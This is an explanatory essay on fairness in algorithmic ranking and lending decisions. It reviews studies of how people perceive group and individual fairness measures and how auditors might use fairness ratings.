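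The researchers used two measures of group fairness. NDKL shows whether each group has its proportional share of the top places, with more weight on the highest ones. ARP compares pairs of students from different groups and shows whether students from each group rank higher equally often.

Participants cared much more about grades than about either fairness measure. In one version, all four students in one group had higher grades than anyone in the other. Ranking them by grade gave $26,000 to the first group and $10,000 to the second. This is as unfair as possible on both measures, but participants still tended to rate the ranking as fair. The same happened when the groups had two and six members. With two groups of four, a ranking that satisfied both measures perfectly had to put the student with the lower grade first in eight pairs of students. Participants generally found rankings less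 acceptable the further they departed from grade order.

Participants preferred NDKL to ARP overall, but Alkhathlan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the NDKL rankings staying closer to the grades. Comparing two rankings that both follow the grades exactly, one with balanced groups and one without, is a better test of whether group balance matters. With two groups of four, the published estimates favour the balanced ranking in all four versions of the experiment. With groups of two and six, they favour it in only three of eight. Group balance may therefore have made some difference, but not a consistent one.

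These results fit the complaint of the red applicant who loses her loan to someone with a lower score. A ranking can give two groups equal shares and still seem unfair because one student did better than another and received less. People can see that by comparing two rows of a table, but they have to work out whether the groups are balanced.

The experiment made grades especially important, though, because Alkhathlan and colleagues described the awards as merit scholarships and gave participants no other information about merit. Some participants commented that the district should also consider students' social and economic circumstances, but that they would need to know what those circumstances were. The researchers also told participants that a committee had made the rankings, so people might react differently to rankings made by an algorithm.

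Even in this setting, people didn't judge every ranking by grades alone. When grades varied widely and six Black students had higher grades than two White ones, 92% of participants rated the ranking that followed the grades positively. When the six students with higher grades were White and the other two were Black, only 70% did, even though the grades, order and money were the same.

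## Should it count against a system that people find it unfair?

Suppose 80 of 100 reds but only 40 of 100 blues have high credit scores. A bank can expect complaints whether it lends by score or gives both groups the same number of loans. How much weight these complaints deserve depends partly on whether the people complaining hold different ideals of fairness, or share an ideal but disagree about the facts.

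### One ideal or two?

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that the two ideals don't conflict. People usually link group measures with egalitarianism and individual fairness with consistency, which means treating like cases alike. But consistency doesn't settle which cases are alike, and egalitarian ideas can help to decide. Many egalitarians think nobody should be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose. In Binns's example, two candidates have the same exam score, but one took the exam in her second language. She may be the better candidate, because she did equally well despite a language barrier. A measure of similarity that accounts for the barrier is both consistent and egalitarian.

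On this view, a bank must first decide why its groups differ. Binns imagines a bank whose records show that women repay less reliably than men. Perhaps clerks gave men more time to pay, or more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank considers these causes unjust, it can adjust the women's records before comparing them with the men's, or aim for equal approval rates. If it thinks the difference comes from personal choices, it can compare the records as they stand, or require equal calibration, meaning that a predicted 70% chance of repayment is equally reliable for both sexes.

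| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust circumstances | Compare people after adjusting for their group's disadvantage | Equal approval rates |
| Personal choices | Compare people's records as they stand | Equal calibration |

Binns argues that the measures within each row express the same view and that the real disagreement is between the rows. A man who objects to losing his loan to a woman with a worse record is disputing the bank's explanation of why her record is worse.

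The argument works best when one explanation covers the whole difference. Suppose the bank with red and blue applicants concludes that injustice kept 20 blues out of the high-score category, and that the rest of the gap has an innocent cause. Adjusting the scores would give loans to 80 reds and 60 blues. To equalise approval rates, the bank would still have to reject some people while approving others with worse adjusted scores, so the two measures would conflict again. Binns could reply that the bank should now equalise approval rates only among people with the same adjusted score. That would remove the conflict, but the group measure would then depend on the same difficult judgements of similarity as the individual one.

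Some philosophers would also object to grouping the two concerns together. The book chapter *Fairness* treats calibration as a compelling measure of fairness, but warns that making a system fair in this sense can mean sacrificing other kinds of justice.

People may also judge fairness to individuals differently from fairness across groups. In *Microjustice and macrojustice* (1981), the psychologist Philip Brickman and his co-authors call the fairness of rewards to each person "microjustice" and the fairness of the overall distribution "macrojustice". They argue that people use different criteria for each, and that fair rewards for every individual don't guarantee a fair distribution. Someone could think the bank is right to refuse each low scorer and still think it wrong that reds get twice as many loans. This is compatible with Binns's argument, which is about the principles that justify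 a measure, not how people form opinions. But the same person may give different answers in a survey about one applicant's refusal and a survey about the bank's totals.

### Like treatment can still be unfair

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. He imagines an admissions system that treats everyone alike by rejecting every applicant, and capable students can rightly complain about it. In another example, the designers of a system that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason.

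The loan bank could do something similar. If it arbitrarily took 20 percentage points off everyone's chance of a loan, high scorers would have a 50% chance and low scorers 10%. The difference between them would still be 40 points, so a model that satisfied individual fairness before would still satisfy it. Fleisher recommends using individual and group measures together, but the group measures wouldn't help here either, because the bank would approve 30% of each colour with equal error rates and its accuracy would stay at 70%. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) describes other ways to manipulate a model without violating individual fairness.

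One could answer that such a bank is harsh but not unfair. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, hold that a definition of fairness should rest on comparisons between people, and here no applicant does worse than a similar one. Fleisher replies that "unfair" seems to fit the rejected students' complaint, and that fairness, on many accounts, requires treatment that nobody could reasonably reject. The choice of word matters less than the practical problem that these applicants have a good complaint and an auditor who only compares applicants with one another won't find it.

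Fleisher also argues that the principle can't define fairness, because we need a prior idea of fairness to apply it. One of his imaginary universities prefers White applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each can choose a measure of similarity under which its decisions satisfy the principle. To choose between those measures, we have to judge which use of race is fair.

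Sometimes there may be no suitable measure of how similar two people are. Fleisher describes a committee that can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose meant that the two students were equally far from the ideal one, Bridget would have to be as far from it as Claire was both before and after the retake. That is impossible, because Claire's higher score moved her closer to the ideal. If this is a reasonable way to judge applicants, two careful people can disagree about who is similar to whom without either making a mistake. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) likewise calls similarity between people an essentially contested idea.

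### Why listen to the people affected?

The people who bear the consequences of these contested judgements have a claim to take part in making them. Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, question how far the public can regard a system as fair when a select few have chosen its fairness criteria. They analysed 3,697 written answers in which members of a German survey panel explained how fair they found various automated decisions. The answers covered the human side of decisions, faults in the data, effects on society and properties of AI, a much wider range of topics than error rates for groups. Binns adds that even a decision-maker with the right assumptions may lack the legitimate authority to use a model for important decisions.

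This is a good reason to consult people, but a fairness rating is a poor substitute for consent. A borrower who gives a bank five out of seven hasn't agreed to anything, and she may never have had the chance to refuse. A low rating also doesn't show that she could reasonably reject the bank's rule, because that depends on her reasons, which the rating doesn't include.

People may also notice wrongs that group statistics miss. *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023) observes that a person mainly cares whether the decision about her is fair. It describes a hiring model that selects enough applicants from disadvantaged gender groups but picks the less suitable ones. They fail at interview, and opponents of fairness rules can then cite them as a warning. Comparing selection rates would not reveal this problem, but comparing how often the model rejects well-qualified people from each group probably would.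 *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* argues more broadly that group criteria are at least as powerful as individual ones for diagnosing bias.

However, statistics can't reflect information that nobody collected. An applicant may know that her file contains a mistake or that an illness explains her missed payments, and she knows what she wants. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) shows that giving similar people similar outcomes can leave some of them with outcomes they like less. It considers an alternative called envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another person's outcome to their own. Differences in preference matter little for loans, which nearly all applicants want, but they could matter for kindergarten places or working hours.

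A person can't easily tell whether a refusal was part of a pattern. Suppose a blue applicant with a high score knows that the bank is either unbiased or favours reds, and thinks each equally likely. The unbiased bank would refuse her 30% of the time and the biased one 50%, so a single refusal should raise her estimate of the chance of bias only from 50% to about 63%. An auditor who checks 50 high-scoring blue applicants can learn much more, because the unbiased bank would refuse about 15 of them and the biased one about 25, a difference too large to attribute easily to luck. Complaints are therefore most useful when someone collects them and checks them against the bank's decisions.

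### Three reasons for distrust

The obvious objection to using fairness ratings is that they follow self-interest. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, failing lowered ratings far more than unequal error rates did. An auditor might try to correct for self-interest by comparing only people who got the same result, but this can also remove the effect of bias against a group, which works partly by giving its members worse results.

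Suppose getting a loan raises an applicant's rating by one point and nothing else affects ratings. The table shows how much higher the reds' average rating would be than the blues' at three banks. In the last row, 80% of reds and 40% of blues have high scores, and the bank approves every high scorer and nobody else.

| Bank | All applicants | Applicants with the same result | Applicants with high scores |
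|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased towards reds | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Approves only high scorers | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The overall gap is largest at a bank that makes no mistakes by its own standard, and comparing people with the same result doesn't reveal the biased bank at all. Only the comparison among high scorers does. An auditor who knows who merited a loan can therefore learn something about bias even from purely selfish ratings. But if injustice has lowered the blues' scores, this comparison won't show it, which again raises the question Binns thinks a bank must answer first.

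Another objection is that people who gain from bias seldom complain. If a disfavoured tenth of a bank's customers lowered their ratings by 1.4 points, as in the loan experiments of 2024, and nobody else reacted, the average would fall by only 0.14 points. This is a good reason not to rely on averages, but it doesn't justify ignoring the minority. An auditor can report each group's ratings separately and not treat the majority's contentment as evidence that the system is fair.

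Ratings are harder to interpret when they come from people who are used to bias. These people may suspect a system that treats them equally and react less to one that doesn't, as the women in Utz's experiments seemed to do. According to *Social Justice*, an encyclopedia entry, people in disadvantaged positions are more likely to see unequal rewards as unfair, but clear expectations based on objective indicators make such inequalities more acceptable. An auditor could also ask people to rate a system known to be unbiased. The difference between the two ratings would correct for general suspicion, but not for a weaker reaction to real bias. A small difference might mean that the system is nearly fair or that people had expected nothing better, and the auditor would need the bank's decisions to tell which.

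Collecting more ratings won't solve this because, as Fleisher points out, averaging removes random errors but not a bias that people share. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of four points and everyone also leans half a point in the same direction. With 10,000 ratings, the random error in the average shrinks to 0.04 points, but the half-point lean remains. Fleisher still thinks moral judgements are evidence. Philosophers rely on them too, but test them against principles and theories and sometimes revise them.

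### When people choose the standard themselves

Researchers can ask people what a system should achieve instead of asking them to rate a finished one. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) did this in *I think this is fair* with 30 people who had no training in building AI. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher, examining a model that classed loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The participants chose which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each, and how much unfairness to tolerate. The researchers didn't tell them how the model would rate them personally, so that their own results wouldn't sway them.

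The analysis covers 26 participants. It leaves out four who cared about whether the model used the right information to judge who could afford a loan, rather than about its results for different groups. The 26 protected about six characteristics on average. Most chose gender, age and whether the applicant was a foreign worker, but 15 also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number. One participant thought this was irrelevant to creditworthiness.

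Participants paired a characteristic with a fairness measure 128 times, and nobody chose demographic parity, which experts often use. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, which Luo and colleagues explained as getting the same result if only that characteristic changed. They used measures they had devised themselves 28 times, often by combining existing ones, and equal opportunity 20 times.

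The popularity of counterfactual fairness seems to support individual over group fairness, but participants may not have seen what the measure assumes. It treats a blue applicant's credit score as sound, because it changes her colour but not her score. In Binns's terms, this compares people's records as they stand, which makes sense if the groups differ because of personal choices. A participant could choose the measure simply because colour shouldn't matter, without noticing that it ignores any injustice already reflected in the scores. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that adopting the most popular choices might not protect against biases in society's values.

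Participants also tolerated only small deviations, averaging about 3% to 6% for the most common pairings, compared with the 10% or 20% that experts often allow. Such limits may be hard to check with little data. The model's test set contained 200 applicants. If 60 were women and the true approval rate was 70% for both sexes, chance alone would produce a gap in approval rates of more than five percentage points about half the time. An audit that applied the participants' limits would need many more cases.

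The sample was small, and most participants were young and highly educated, so the exact counts may not generalise. But ten of the 26 changed their priorities by the end of the session, which suggests that a quick survey may record views that people would revise after some thought.

### Better ratings, same refusal

A company may be able to improve its fairness ratings without making better decisions. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people read about a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Some saw how much each factor had counted and what would have led to approval. Some read that an employee checked decisions when the algorithm's confidence was low. The researchers also varied whether the applicant could object and send more information, ask a new person to decide, or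 do neither.

Explanations made participants think the bank had informed the applicant more fairly, and a right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The employee's checks made no detectable difference, though 75 participants asked for more human involvement. Participants who rated the information and the procedure more highly also rated the process as fairer overall, and the link was stronger for the procedure.

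Some of this is close to true by definition. For instance, the questions about information asked whether it was thorough, and the right to appeal had by far its largest effect on whether participants thought the decision could be corrected. The right to appeal did less to make them feel that the applicant had a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of the applicant's voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with a chance to object and −0.65 with a new decision-maker, but stayed negative. Many participants wanted the applicant to be able to discuss the case with someone. That resembles what Binns calls individual justice, judging a case on its own particulars instead of generalising from people with similar data. He argues that individual fairness can't provide this because it still gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features.

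Yurrita and colleagues studied observers, partly to limit the influence of personal results, so we can't tell whether an appeal would console someone who had been denied a loan. In the experiment by Esch and colleagues, where participants did receive their own results, explanations didn't soften the effect of a bad one.

The refusal was the same in every version, so explanations improved ratings without changing who got a loan. Yurrita and colleagues warn that companies could use explanations to make a system look fairer than it is. A right to appeal, by contrast, can change the result if somebody reads the appeals and sometimes grants them.

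### What should an audit do with ratings?

An auditor who uses people's fairness ratings as evidence about a system should treat them as a reason to investigate, never as proof that the system is fair. The auditor should report the ratings by group, result and qualification, ask people for their reasons, and check those reasons against the decisions. If blues with high scores are unusually unhappy, the auditor should check how often the bank refuses them. The auditor should still investigate if they are content, because they may not know how the bank treats reds.

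One can also hold that feeling fairly treated is good in itself. Believing that an institution has wronged you is unpleasant even if you are mistaken, and a bank that can spare its customers this at little cost has some reason to do so. But a bank could also make customers feel fairly treated by hiding its approval rates, so the feeling should count for much less when it depends on ignorance. An audit of whether people feel fairly treated should concentrate on those who were refused, tell them how the system treats each group, and then ask whether they understood the decision and had a chance to respond. It should also report how often appeals succeed in each group, since appeals that never succeed give people no real say.

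Fairness ratings are most straightforward as a measure of acceptance. A public body may need to know whether people will tolerate a system, since even mistaken objections can bring one down. Szafran and Bach cite research linking perceived fairness to trust in algorithms and satisfaction with them. The auditor needs a representative sample of everyone the system affects, including people who stopped applying or never did, because the number of remaining customers is a poor guide to opinion. The auditor should also ask people directly whether the system should make these decisions, since they can notice bias without wanting to abandon the algorithm. Widespread acceptance would show that the system can probably survive, but a majority can easily accept a system that wrongs a minority.
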